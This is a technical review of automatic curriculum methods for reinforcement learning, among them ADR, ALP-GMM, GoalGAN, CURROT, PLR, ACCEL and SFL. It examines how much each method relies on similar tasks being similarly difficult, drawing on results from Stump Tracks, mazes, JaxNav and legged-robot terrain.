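OpenAI introduced Automatic Domain Randomization (ADR) in 2019, in its work on solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. ADR keeps a range for each parameter and draws tasks uniformly from those ranges, which at first contain only a single easy task. In some episodes, it sets one parameter to the upper or lower border of its range and records the return. It moves that border outwards if the average return there is high enough and inwards if it is too low. In the version that Romac and colleagues tuned for the Stump Tracks obstacle course, ADR averages ten returns from a border, then widens the range if the average is above 180 and narrows it if the average is below 0.

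ADR doesn't test tasks beyond its borders. As Romac and colleagues point out, it assumes that if the tasks at a border are too hard, the tasks further out are at least as hard. Lipschitz continuity doesn't guarantee this, because difficulty could rise gently to a level the agent can't manage and then fall again. ADR also doesn't always need Lipschitz continuity, since a sudden drop in difficulty wouldn't stop it. It needs an unbroken region of manageable tasks that leads from the starting task to the rest of the space.

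If an agent can learn any task up to one level harder than the hardest it has mastered, ADR masters only two of the eight shuffled settings in the earlier row, whose difficulties are 5, 6, 1, 2, 7, 8, 3 and 4. It starts at the setting with difficulty 1, expands to the 2 beside it, and stops because the next settings on either side are a 6 and a 7. A teacher that picks settings at random eventually finds the 3, then the 4, and so on up to the 8. ADR would also master all eight if the settings were in order of difficulty.

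*Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (2019) introduced ALP-GMM, which favors tasks on which the agent's return is changing quickly. It compares the agent's return on each new task with its return on similar earlier tasks. The absolute difference is called the *absolute learning progress*. ALP-GMM then clusters recent tasks by fitting several Gaussian distributions to their parameters and learning progress. It draws most new tasks from clusters with high progress and a few at random from the whole space.

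This measure assumes that a fixed policy earns similar returns on neighbouring tasks. If a policy scores 230 on one side of a cliff and 0 on the other, comparing two tasks across the cliff gives an apparent progress of 230 even if the agent has learned nothing. Luck can also look like progress. If a policy scores 230 on half of its attempts at a task and 0 on the rest, two random attempts differ by 115 on average. But ALP-GMM doesn't need a smooth path between clusters, because they can be anywhere in the space.

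*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents GoalGAN, a method that trains a neural network to turn random numbers into tasks of intermediate difficulty, on which the agent succeeds between 25% and 75% of the time. A second network learns to recognise such tasks.

Smoothness guarantees that there are intermediate tasks for GoalGAN to find between the easy and hard ones. If the success rate changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, any path from tasks above 75% to tasks below 25% crosses a stretch of intermediate tasks at least $0.5/K$ long. In the earlier example of a walker that can clear stumps up to 3 units high, $K$ is about 4 for a track with one stump, and the intermediate tasks have mean heights from 2.93 to 3.07. With ten stumps, $K$ is about 7, and the range narrows to between 2.81 and 2.89. If the success rate jumps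 from 100% to 0%, there may be no intermediate tasks.

The network also turns similar random numbers into similar tasks, so it can't cover two separate regions of suitable tasks without proposing some of the unsuitable ones between them. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier) addresses goal spaces with discontinuities and rare rewards, where most goals are hard to reach. Its method chooses goals of intermediate difficulty using a learned model of which goals the agent can reach.

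Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning (SPDL) starts with a Gaussian distribution over easy tasks and gradually shifts it towards a target distribution, while trying to keep the agent's average return high. It assumes that difficulty increases gradually along the way. Unlike ADR, SPDL is still pulled towards its target when the agent fails, so an unlucky start doesn't necessarily stop the curriculum from progressing.

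### Shuffling an obstacle course

Romac and colleagues' shuffled version of Stump Tracks tests how much these teachers depend on neighbouring tasks. The course has two parameters, the stumps' mean height (0 to 3) and their spacing (0 to 6). Shuffling rearranges pieces of each parameter's range, so when a teacher selects a height from one piece, the generator uses the corresponding height from another.

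Only the tasks' neighbours change, so a teacher that picks uniformly at random is as likely to pick any given task as before. Random selection is therefore a good control.

Romac and colleagues trained each agent for 20 million steps and repeated every experiment with 32 seeds. They then counted how many of 100 test tasks the agent had mastered, with mastery defined as a return above 230, which requires reaching the last part of the track. In one condition, the teachers received expert knowledge, including a region of easy tasks to start from. In another, ADR and SPDL started in a random region, and GoalGAN and ALP-GMM had no easy region to start from.

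The table shows the average percentage of test tasks that agents mastered with each teacher, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Teacher | Easy start, original course | Easy start, shuffled course | No easy start, original course | No easy start, shuffled course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 43.4 ± 7.2 | 17.0 ± 20.9 | 24.1 ± 20.8 | 17.0 ± 19.6 |
| ALP-GMM | 49.3 ± 5.9 | 42.5 ± 7.3 | 47.1 ± 13.9 | 44.2 ± 7.1 |
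| GoalGAN | 51.9 ± 7.3 | 41.2 ± 12.6 | 29.9 ± 26.2 | 34.7 ± 19.1 |
| SPDL | 34.0 ± 10.6 | 31.0 ± 11.2 | 18.5 ± 20.8 | 18.1 ± 15.8 |
| Random selection | – | 30.3 ± 7.7 | – | 30.3 ± 7.7 |

With an easy start, shuffling the task space reduced ADR's score from 43.4% to 17.0%, well below random selection. ALP-GMM's score fell by only about 7 points and stayed 12 points above random selection. Romac and colleagues attribute ADR's failure to unfeasible regions in the middle of the shuffled space, which block its expansion.

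However, this drop may overstate the effect of ruggedness. On the shuffled course, an easy start no longer helped, and ADR scored 17.0% with or without it, possibly because shuffling had put harder tasks at the starting coordinates. Romac and colleagues don't say whether they moved the start along with its piece of the range.

The spread of the results fits this explanation. If 39% of the runs had reached ADR's usual score of 43.4% and the others had mastered nothing, the average would be 17% and the standard deviation about 21 points, almost exactly as observed. If the easy start had still worked, nearly every run should have mastered at least some tasks.

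The comparison without an easy start avoids this problem, because ADR's starting region is random on both courses. Shuffling reduced the score from 24.1% to 17.0% in this comparison, but the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. These results clearly show that ADR relies on a good start, but it remains unclear how ruggedness affects it separately.

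ALP-GMM's loss is small, but its exact size is uncertain too. Romac and colleagues did two sets of runs without an easy start on the original course, and ALP-GMM scored 52.1% in one and 47.1% in the other. GoalGAN lost 11 points with an easy start and gained 5 without one, though the gain is within the noise. SPDL's score changed little, but this is weak evidence that ruggedness doesn't affect it, because even with an easy start it did only slightly better than random selection on the shuffled course. Its Gaussian target also concentrated training on the middle of the parameter space, while the test tasks covered the space evenly.

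Shuffling also appears to slow the search. After 5 million steps on the shuffled course, even ALP-GMM hadn't had enough time to find and exploit the regions where the agent learned fastest.

The test is mild because the task space stays smooth within each piece. If Romac and colleagues had cut the height range into four pieces, for example, two heights 0.03 apart would have only about a 3% chance of falling on opposite sides of a cut. They also shuffled height and spacing separately, so all the tasks in a band of heights moved together. A generator that reshuffles its random draws whenever a parameter changes could put a jump between almost any two neighbouring tasks, which would make it much harder for ALP-GMM to measure progress. However, Romac and colleagues tuned every teacher on the original course, so different settings might have done better on the shuffled one.

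### Parkour is hard for more than one reason

In Parkour, where a small change in the parameters can block a track, Romac and colleagues trained agents with three different bodies, using 16 seeds for each. ALP-GMM again did best. Its agents mastered an average of 26.4% of test tasks, compared with 20.3% for GoalGAN, 16.9% for random selection, 13.5% for SPDL and 6.7% for ADR. The standard deviations ranged from 17 to 30 points, partly because results differed widely between bodies. For the two-legged walker alone, ALP-GMM scored 42.7%, random selection 27.3% and ADR 14.7%.

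These results don't isolate the effect of ruggedness either, because most Parkour tracks are impossible and ADR and SPDL had to start in a random region. This combination can lower ADR's score even without shuffling, as it did in a version of Stump Tracks with taller stumps, where almost 80% of tasks are impossible but difficulty still rises steadily with stump height. Starting in a random region, ADR mastered 7.8% of the test tasks, similar to its score in Parkour, while random selection mastered 18.0%. With an easy start, ADR mastered 45.3%.

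The chimpanzee-like climber mastered no more than 1% of the tests under any teacher. When Romac and colleagues removed impossible tasks by restricting the generator to easier terrain without water, the climber mastered more than 6% with random task selection alone, in half as many training steps.

### Optimal transport and the choice of distance

Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* that a curriculum can jump between very different tasks even when it seems to change gradually. SPDL and related methods limit each change using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability two distributions give each task but does not account for how far apart the tasks are.

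Suppose easy tasks have parameters between 0 and 1, and the target tasks have parameters between 9 and 10. The starting distribution is uniform over the easy tasks and the target distribution is uniform over the target tasks, except that each has a density of one millionth everywhere else. The curricula that Klink and colleagues criticise multiply powers of the two densities together. Halfway through such a curriculum, the easy tasks and the target tasks each get 49.8% of the probability, and the tasks in between get only 0.4%. With two Gaussians of equal width, the same calculation gives a Gaussian halfway between them, so the problem doesn't show up in methods restricted to Gaussians.

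Constraining the average return doesn't fix this. If a policy earns 1 on easy tasks and 0 on hard ones, an equal mix of the two averages 0.5, even though no task is of intermediate difficulty.

Klink and colleagues' method, CURROT, replaces both rules. It measures changes using the Wasserstein distance, and it requires a sufficient return on every training task instead of on average. If $q$ is the current distribution over tasks and $\mu$ is the target, CURROT chooses the next distribution $p$ by solving

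$$\min_p W_2(p,\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi,c)\ge\delta \text{ whenever } p(c)>0, \qquad W_2(p,q)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $W_2$ is the square root of the average squared distance that probability moves under the plan that minimizes this average. The threshold $\delta$ is the minimum return on a training task, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of each change. In the example, the distribution halfway between the start and the target covers tasks from 4.5 to 5.5. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this method and lowers the threshold over time.

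In practice, CURROT keeps a few hundred training tasks and pairs each with a target task. It moves each training task towards its target by at most $\epsilon$, as long as the predicted return stays above the threshold. The prediction is an average of returns on earlier tasks, with weights that fall quickly with distance. A result from a task $\epsilon$ away gets 0.4% of the weight of a result from the same task.

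CURROT therefore relies on the distance both to predict returns and to decide how far to move. If two tasks are close under that distance but require very different behaviour, both steps can go wrong.

Klink and colleagues tested this in a maze on a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent must walk around a long wall to reach a goal. Tasks differ only in the goal's position. They kept the tasks the same and changed only the distance the teacher used. The table shows the final return on the target goals, averaged over 20 seeds, without the optional setting that spreads out the training tasks.

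| Distance between two goals | CURROT | GRADIENT |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest walking route | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Difference in the best policy's return | 0 | 0.55 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0.01 |

GRADIENT, a related method, fixes the path from the starting distribution to the target in advance and moves along it when the agent's average return is high enough. Both methods worked well with walking distance and failed with straight-line distance.

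Two goals on opposite sides of the wall can be close in a straight line but a long walk apart. Measuring by walking distance avoids this problem, because if two goals are five steps apart, the shortest routes to them from the same starting point differ in length by at most five steps.

Using the difference in return as the distance has the same drawback as sorting levels by difficulty, because two goals in opposite directions can be equally hard to reach and so have a distance of zero. CURROT did better with this distance when Klink and colleagues forced it to use more varied goals, with returns between 0.38 and 0.45. More variety didn't help when CURROT used straight-line distance.

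### A flexible policy can make up for a poor distance

A poor measure of distance between tasks doesn't always ruin the curriculum. In *Tracking Control for a Spherical Pendulum via Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Klink, Wolf and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to balance a pendulum while its tip followed a figure of eight. Each task was a path described by 51 numbers, which determine how the tip's acceleration changes over time. Equal distances between lists of these numbers can mean very different distances between paths, partly because an early change in acceleration has longer to shift the path than a late one.

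Klink and colleagues compared curricula based on the distance between the lists with curricula based on the distance between the paths. The list-based curricula produced training paths that looked nothing like the target paths. To the researchers' surprise, the agents learned about equally fast with either distance, and faster than without a curriculum. Describing the paths with just two numbers, their width in each direction, didn't speed up learning either.

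The policy's input explains this. At each moment, the input contained about one second of the path ahead, so the policy could apply what it had learned on one section to similar sections elsewhere. Klink and colleagues then replaced this input with the list of 51 numbers and the current time. The new input still determined the whole path, but the policy could no longer easily identify sections that different paths shared.

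With this input, learning slowed for every curriculum. Under the curriculum based on the distance between lists, the training tasks hardly got closer to the target over 2,000 rounds. Without a curriculum, none of the ten runs learned to complete the target paths. How smooth the task space needs to be therefore depends partly on how well the agent generalises from the information it receives.

### Learning which tasks are similar

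When tasks have no obvious distance between them, a teacher can learn one. In *Adaptive Procedural Task Generation for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Fang, Savarese and colleagues (2020) note that a small change in a poorly chosen parameter space can completely change the behaviour a task requires. Their method, APT-Gen, therefore compares tasks by the agent's experience instead of by their parameters.

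APT-Gen uses one network to generate tasks and another to estimate, from what happened when the agent attempted a task, the probability that it was the target task. If the second network can't distinguish a generated task from the target, APT-Gen counts the two as similar. It then searches for tasks that are as similar to the target as possible while keeping the average return above a threshold. This works even when the target's parameters are unknown or the generator can't produce the target.

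Fang and colleagues report that APT-Gen did substantially better than earlier methods in grid worlds and robotic manipulation, using 6 to 10 times as many parameters as previous work. However, its threshold applies to average return, so a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks could in principle also meet it. APT-Gen still needs networks that predict similarity and return from the generating parameters, and these predictions are harder to learn if similarity and return change abruptly as the parameters vary.

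Before the curriculum begins, CLUTR trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on randomly generated tasks. The teacher then chooses tasks in the compressed space. Training for reconstruction can place tasks with similar layouts close together in this space, but it doesn't by itself group tasks by difficulty. A maze with an open door and the same maze with the door filled in would probably be close together, even if filling in the door made the maze impossible to solve.

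### Terrain curricula for legged robots

Curricula for legged robots usually vary parameters such as the height of a step or the width of a gap. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes several ways recent work automates this, including changing how often each terrain appears and adjusting the ranges of a learned representation. The paper's own method, TACL, uses no terrain parameters. It chooses routes across a fixed map, so a task is a list of points that a four-legged robot has to reach in order.

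TACL first tests the current policy on random routes and records which sections it completes. It then trains an *evaluator*, a network that predicts the chance of failure on a section from the shape of the ground there and just before it, and the angle between the two sections. To create new routes, TACL moves the points at random and favours changes that bring the predicted difficulty closer to a chosen level. It sometimes accepts a change that moves the difficulty further from that level, so unlike ADR, it can pass through unsuitable tasks to reach suitable ones.

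An autoencoder compresses the grid of ground heights into a shorter code, which the evaluator takes as input. To test how much this compression matters, Liu and colleagues trained another evaluator directly on the heights. They measured how often each evaluator correctly predicted success or failure, and how many of 1,000 random routes the trained robot completed in simulation.

| Source of training routes | Evaluator's accuracy | Routes completed |
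|---|---|---|
| Random feasible routes | – | 35.2% |
| TACL without the autoencoder | 67.3% | 47.4% |
| TACL with the autoencoder | 92.5% | 94.6% |

Without the autoencoder, TACL came slightly closer to its chosen difficulty levels, as measured by its own evaluator. But the evaluator was often wrong, so the routes didn't suit the robot.

Liu and colleagues suggest that difficulty doesn't vary smoothly with the raw heights. A small shift in a route can move a platform's edge across a whole row of grid cells, which changes many heights at once but may hardly affect the robot. They argue that the autoencoder's code is smoother, which is plausible, but they don't measure how quickly difficulty changes with distance in either space. The code is also much more compact, which could make difficulty easier to learn from limited data even if the code were no smoother.

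Liu and colleagues also compared TACL with a handcrafted curriculum that uses fixed routes over steps, gaps, hurdles and parkour obstacles, each with ten levels of difficulty. After 50,000 rounds of training, the robot trained with TACL completed 84.25% of the routes at the highest level on average, compared with 65.75% for the handcrafted curriculum and 0% for random routes. TACL did worse only on the parkour obstacles, with 47% against 62%, because they require a specific manoeuvre that its random search rarely finds.

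TACL's lead depends on when training stops. After only 5,000 rounds, the handcrafted curriculum averaged 86.5%, slightly above TACL's final result, but then declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot became too specialised in the fixed routes. In a separate test with platforms no higher than those in training, the robot trained with TACL climbed successfully from varied directions 98.4% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the handcrafted curriculum. An orderly scale of obstacle heights helped the robot learn quickly, but it left out the direction of approach, which also affected whether the robot could climb.

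## Do methods that edit or replay whole levels depend on smoothness too?

Some curriculum methods work with finished levels instead of generating parameters. They replay levels the agent has already seen, test random candidates and keep the suitable ones, or make small changes to levels that suit the agent. Only editing searches neighbouring levels for training tasks, and even it can tolerate many bad neighbours because it tests each new level before keeping it.

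### Replay needs no distance between levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR), which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced in a paper of that name, stores a score for each level the agent has played. The score estimates how much the agent could still learn there. Before each episode, PLR either draws a new level or replays a stored one with probability

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C.$$

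$P_S$ gives higher probability to levels with high scores, and $P_C$ to levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. A simple score uses the *temporal-difference error*, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the agent's prediction of its remaining return. Its magnitude is large when a step is much better or worse than predicted.

Suppose three stored levels rank first, second and third by score, and the agent last played them 1, 2 and 7 episodes ago. If $P_S$ is inversely proportional to rank, $P_C$ is proportional to that number of episodes, and $\rho = 0.3$, PLR replays the levels with probabilities of about 41%, 25% and 34%.

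PLR doesn't use the distance between levels in this calculation, so cutting up and shuffling the parameter space, as Romac and colleagues did with Stump Tracks, wouldn't change which levels it replays. PLR does need a level's score to stay roughly accurate between visits, so the agent shouldn't change too much in that time. Smoothness can still affect how well the agent does on levels it has never played.

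*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still use this replay rule. It also works when the tasks can't be edited. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a database of three million ready-made tasks for XLand-Minigrid, a grid world inspired by XLand. They could use PLR there, but not the editing method ACCEL. PLR's drawback is that it can only choose among levels the generator happens to produce.

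### Filtering needs no neighbours, but many candidates

XLand's training process generates candidate tasks and compares the agent's return $R_\pi$ on each with the return $R_{\text{cont}}$ of a policy that acts at random. Stooke and colleagues accept a task only if it passes three tests:

- The agent rarely scores highly: $\Pr[R_\pi > m_s] < m_{\text{solved}}$.
- The agent usually beats the random policy by a margin: $\Pr[R_\pi > R_{\text{cont}} + m_>] > m_{>\text{cont}}$.
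- The random policy has a low average return: $V_{\text{cont}} < m_{\text{cont}}$.

Each policy plays the task 10 times. In Stooke and colleagues' example, the agent must beat the random policy by more than 2 points all 10 times and never score above 450 out of 900. The random policy must average less than 5. In practice, the thresholds change during training. Several agents train in parallel, and when one clearly outperforms another, a copy of the stronger agent replaces the weaker one, with slightly altered thresholds.

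Stooke and colleagues tested the filter by training agents for 20 billion steps with and without it. They compared the agents' normalised scores at the 10th percentile of tasks, which measure how well an agent does on its weaker tasks. Removing the filter lowered this score by about 65%, while removing the population-based tuning lowered it by only about 20%.

The filter tests every task separately, so misleading results from neighbouring tasks don't affect it. But finding suitable tasks takes many episodes when they are rare. If one candidate in 100 passes and each takes 20 episodes to test, finding one training task takes 2,000 episodes on average.

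### Editing levels that already suit the agent

Editing suitable tasks reduces the number of episodes needed to find new ones if their neighbours are more likely to be suitable than random tasks are. If one edited task in five passed the same tests, finding one would take only 100 episodes.

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, evolves a population of environments, each paired with an agent that trains in it, and sometimes transfers agents between environments. As Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, POET keeps a walking course only if the agent's return is between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. It also fixes the generator's seed, so each parameter setting produces one course.

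XLand uses a similar process, called *world-agent co-evolution*, to create worlds that are hard to navigate. The agent's goal is always to get near a yellow cube, and the first world is an open room. The process repeatedly mutates a world from the training set and lets the agent play the result 100 times. It adds the new world if the agent succeeds at least once but in fewer than half of the episodes, and later removes worlds that no longer meet this condition. A world with a true success rate of 1% has about a 63% chance of meeting it. The range of acceptable difficulty is therefore wide, and the success rate on a world near the middle can change by a fairly large amount without leaving that range.

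Parker-Holder and colleagues' own method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), selects levels by *regret*. For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, this is

$$\text{Regret}^\theta(\pi) = V^\theta(\pi^*) - V^\theta(\pi),$$

the return of the best possible policy $\pi^*$ on that level minus the return of $\pi$. Regret is zero on a level that the agent has mastered. If only success earns a reward, it is also zero on an impossible level, because even the best policy earns nothing there.

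The best policy is usually unknown, so ACCEL uses an estimate called *positive value loss*. At each step of an episode, it adds up the current and later temporal-difference errors, with declining weights, and replaces a negative total with zero. The estimate is the average over all steps. ACCEL then works as follows:

1. It fills a buffer with initial levels, such as empty rooms.
2. Before each round, it decides at random whether to generate a new level or replay one from the buffer. In the maze experiments, it replays 80% of the time.
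3. If it generates a new level, the agent plays it without learning from it. The level enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.
4. If it replays a level, the agent trains on it. ACCEL then edits a copy, for example by adding or removing walls.
5. The agent plays the edited copy without learning from it, and the copy enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

Higher-scoring levels replace lower-scoring ones in the buffer. The agent trains only on replayed levels because *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) showed that if training under this rule reaches an equilibrium, the agent's highest regret on any level is as low as possible. Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

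ACCEL assumes that a policy's regret varies smoothly with the number of edits between levels, so a small edit to a level at the edge of the agent's ability should produce another level near that edge. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) repeats this assumption in its account of ACCEL.

### A maze and its 23 possible edits

In this 5 by 5 maze, the agent starts at S and has to reach G. It can't pass through the walls, marked #.

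```
S . . # .
# # . # .
. . . # .
. # # # .
. . . . G
```

The only route takes 12 steps. An edit switches one tile, other than S or G, between floor and wall, so there are 23 possible edits. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, without discounting, and the agent currently succeeds in 40% of attempts, so its regret is 0.6. The path lengths in the table are exact, but the success rates are made up for illustration.

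| Edit | Number of such edits | Shortest path | Success rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a tile without affecting the length of the route | 5 | 12 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Open a shortcut | 7 | 8 or 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Block the only route | 11 | none | 0% | 0 |

Filling the top right corner, for instance, keeps the difficulty the same, while filling the leftmost tile of the fourth row makes the maze impossible. Each edit changes only one tile, so regret is far from smooth under this distance. But ACCEL would still find a new level with high regret in 5 of 23 attempts on average. It would discard the other new levels and keep the original, so the failed attempts would only use up testing time.

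Blocking a single tile is less risky in an open room. If the 5 by 5 grid had no walls, none of the 23 possible edits would lengthen the shortest path. ACCEL usually starts with an empty room, so it begins in a smooth part of the space, though the space can become more rugged as walls accumulate. In the maze experiments, ACCEL makes five edits before testing the result, so it can also get past an impossible maze. One edit can block the old route while another opens a new one.

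A generator can also remove impossible levels before the agent sees them. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) mutates environments but requires every one to be solvable.

To be useful, neighbouring levels should have similar regret but differ in other ways. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three descendants of one maze that look alike at the start but require the agent to go in different directions. Training on all three discourages the agent from memorising a single route.

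### Editing compared with replay alone

Parker-Holder and colleagues compared ACCEL with the version of PLR that trains only on replayed levels. The agents learned either to navigate mazes or to walk over rough terrain. ACCEL usually started from simple levels, but the researchers also tested a version that used the same random generator as PLR. The table gives average results with standard errors, from five training runs for the mazes and ten for the walker.

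| Test | PLR | ACCEL, same generator as PLR | ACCEL, simple starting levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts solved in 12 new mazes | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Average return on 6 walking courses | 102.5 ± 13.0 | 140.9 ± 23.0 | 202.8 ± 13.6 |

In the mazes, almost all of the gain came from editing, but on the walking courses, more than half came from starting with simple levels. When the methods shared a generator, ACCEL's lead on the walking courses was 38 points, with a standard error of about 26, so it could be due to chance.

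The agents also tried much larger mazes than those they trained on. In 51 by 51 mazes, ACCEL succeeded in 53% of attempts and PLR in 25%. In 101 by 101 mazes, ACCEL's success rate fell to 7–8% and PLR's to 4%.

To isolate the effect of editing, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edited levels with the same number of new random ones. After 10,000 updates, the average success rate on 11 test mazes was 0.58 with the new random levels and 0.79 with ACCEL. An editor trained to maximise estimated regret scored 0.74, slightly below ACCEL's random editing.

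This is good evidence that editing helps in mazes, but it doesn't show that smooth regret is the reason. Editing could also help by building on earlier structures, and it produced mazes with more walls and longer routes than random generation did. A direct test would measure how often edited levels have regret similar to the original's, and how this changes with the number of edits. Stooke and colleagues' mutation measurements concern path lengths rather than regret, so they don't answer this question.

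The available evidence suggests edits don't always have to be very small. Parker-Holder and colleagues tried one to four edits at a time on the walking courses and chose three, but they don't report results for each number. Rutherford and colleagues tried 5, 20 and 50 edits. They chose 5 for a robot navigation task and 20 for mazes with 60 walls. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) presents ATLAS, which edits both the level and the task the agent must complete in it. Turning off either kind of edit significantly reduced performance, while sequences of 20 edits changed it by only about 2%.

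### When estimated regret is wrong

Even if true regret is smooth, an editing method can go wrong by following a poor estimate of it. Rutherford and colleagues examined positive value loss and a second estimate, MaxMC, which compares the highest return so far on a level, $R_{\max}$, with the agent's predictions during an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big),$$

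where $V(o_t)$ is the return that the agent predicts from what it observes. Suppose an agent always reaches a goal worth 1 but can't see it until the end, so it predicts 0.5 for most of the episode. MaxMC is then about 0.5, although the true regret is zero. On a solvable level where the agent has never succeeded and predicts 0, MaxMC is zero, although the true regret is 1.

Rutherford and colleagues tested both estimates in JaxNav, where a simulated robot uses a laser scanner to navigate around obstacles. They compared the estimates with *learnability*, defined as $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but also gave high scores to many levels the agent had already solved.

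As a result, the agents spent much of their time on levels they had mastered. In the buffers of PLR and ACCEL, average success rates ranged from 84% to 97%, and average learnability was only 0.01 or 0.02. Smoothness doesn't help ACCEL here, because if success rates vary smoothly, an agent that has mastered a level will probably succeed on its edited copies too.

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), filters random levels without editing them. In JaxNav, it regularly tested 5,000 levels and kept the 100 with the highest learnability, on which the agent succeeded about 59% of the time. In both JaxNav and mazes, agents trained with SFL did better on their hardest levels than agents trained with PLR or ACCEL did on theirs. On hand-designed mazes, where Parker-Holder and colleagues had found a large advantage for ACCEL, most methods performed similarly.

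Using learnability as the score in PLR and ACCEL improved their results in JaxNav, but SFL still did best. Neighbouring levels are therefore not essential when random candidates are quick to test. A JaxNav run took about 46 minutes with SFL, compared with 42 for ACCEL, because SFL could simulate thousands of levels in parallel. Rutherford and colleagues warn that random sampling may fail in very large spaces where valid levels are rare.

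True regret also worked well where it could be calculated. In JaxNav, choosing solvable levels with the highest failure rates matched SFL. Without the solvability check, the same rule did poorly because it tended to select impossible levels.

### Better scores for levels

Learnability is better suited to a smooth search than regret is. If two levels have success rates $p$ and $q$, their learnabilities differ by $|p-q|\,|1-p-q|$, which is at most $|p-q|$. Learnability is therefore smooth wherever the success rate is. Regret can jump from 1 to 0 between a solvable level and an impossible one, even when the agent's success rate is zero on both.

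Learnability gives a difficult level that the agent could eventually solve the same score as one that nobody can solve. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises SFL for this, and its own method trains a classifier to predict which tasks are feasible.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that regret can also stay high when the agent has nothing left to learn, because of chance or hidden information. It notes that learnability equals the variance of the return when the return is always 0 or 1. But chance can inflate this score too. If a coin toss decides whether the agent succeeds, learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25 however long the agent trains.

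Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a new estimate of regret called Maximised Negative Advantage and report that it identifies challenging levels better than earlier estimates. Combined with their level generator, it consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments. They are particularly concerned with spaces where a small subset of parameter settings requires a much more complex policy, and random sampling could easily miss those settings.

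*TRACED* (2025) adds a second term to positive value loss, based on how badly a model predicts the next state. According to a theorem in its appendix, this gives a tighter bound on the error, but the proof uses an upper limit on one part of the regret in place of that part's actual value. If the actual value is zero, the added term can make a correct estimate wrong.

### New terrain from a robot's failures

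Small edits are harder to define when a language model writes the levels as code, because the number of characters changed is a poor measure of the distance between tasks. Eurekaverse uses a language model to write terrain programs for four-legged robots and revise them according to how well the trained robots perform. Moving a decimal point could widen a gap from 0.3 to 3 metres and make it impossible to cross, while rewriting the whole program could leave the terrain exactly the same.

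*FCTS* (Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more information about what the robot can't do. The method runs 512 trials on each validation terrain to find where the robot most often stops. The model then receives the cause of the failure, the robot's orientation, images, and a height map of the surrounding 8 by 8 metres. It writes one terrain that reproduces the problem, one that varies the shape of the ground but keeps the same challenge, and one that combines the two. The method relies on the language model's judgement of what counts as the same challenge instead of an explicit distance.

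FCTS searches a tree of saved policies, where each branch is a training run on new terrain. To estimate the value of a policy, it tries three continuations of two training rounds each. A terrain that brings no immediate improvement can therefore get a high value if it helps the robot learn later. Half of the training terrain in each run comes from earlier in the same branch, so that the robot doesn't forget what it has learned. The search completes about 25 branches in 24 hours.

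On two medium-difficulty routes across a reconstructed debris site, FCTS succeeded in 85.8% of trials, compared with 28.4% for the best alternative. On hard routes, the figures were 44.7% and 14.9%. At a second site with exposed beams, FCTS did worse than Eurekaverse on one route (10.2% versus 25.0%) but better than a modified Eurekaverse on another (27.7% versus 23.8%).

These gains don't show how much the failure reports helped, because Parameswaran and colleagues didn't test the reports separately from the tree search. FCTS also tested its saved policies on the target site to choose the final one, which could account for some of its lead. The researchers didn't measure whether similar terrains are similarly difficult, so it's unclear whether FCTS benefits from smoothness or succeeds without it.

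## What does a score on held-out levels mean when the task space is smooth or rugged?

Researchers usually test a trained agent on *held-out* levels, which it did not train on. A high score could mean that the agent has learned a general skill. If the training levels lie close together in a smooth task space, it could also mean that every test level was nearly the same as one the agent had already played. In a rugged space, a nearby training level helps less, but a high average can hide a few levels on which the agent always fails.

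### Three policies with the same score

Suppose that each level has one parameter $c$ between 0 and 1, and that the agent succeeds if it throws a ball with a strength within 0.01 of $c$. After training on 500 evenly spaced levels, it might have learned any of three policies:

- **Copying:** use the throw from the most similar training level.
- **Blending:** draw a straight line between the throws from the training levels on either side. Beyond the last training level, copy that level's throw.
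- **Rule:** throw with strength $c$.

| Training levels | Test levels | Copying | Blending | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
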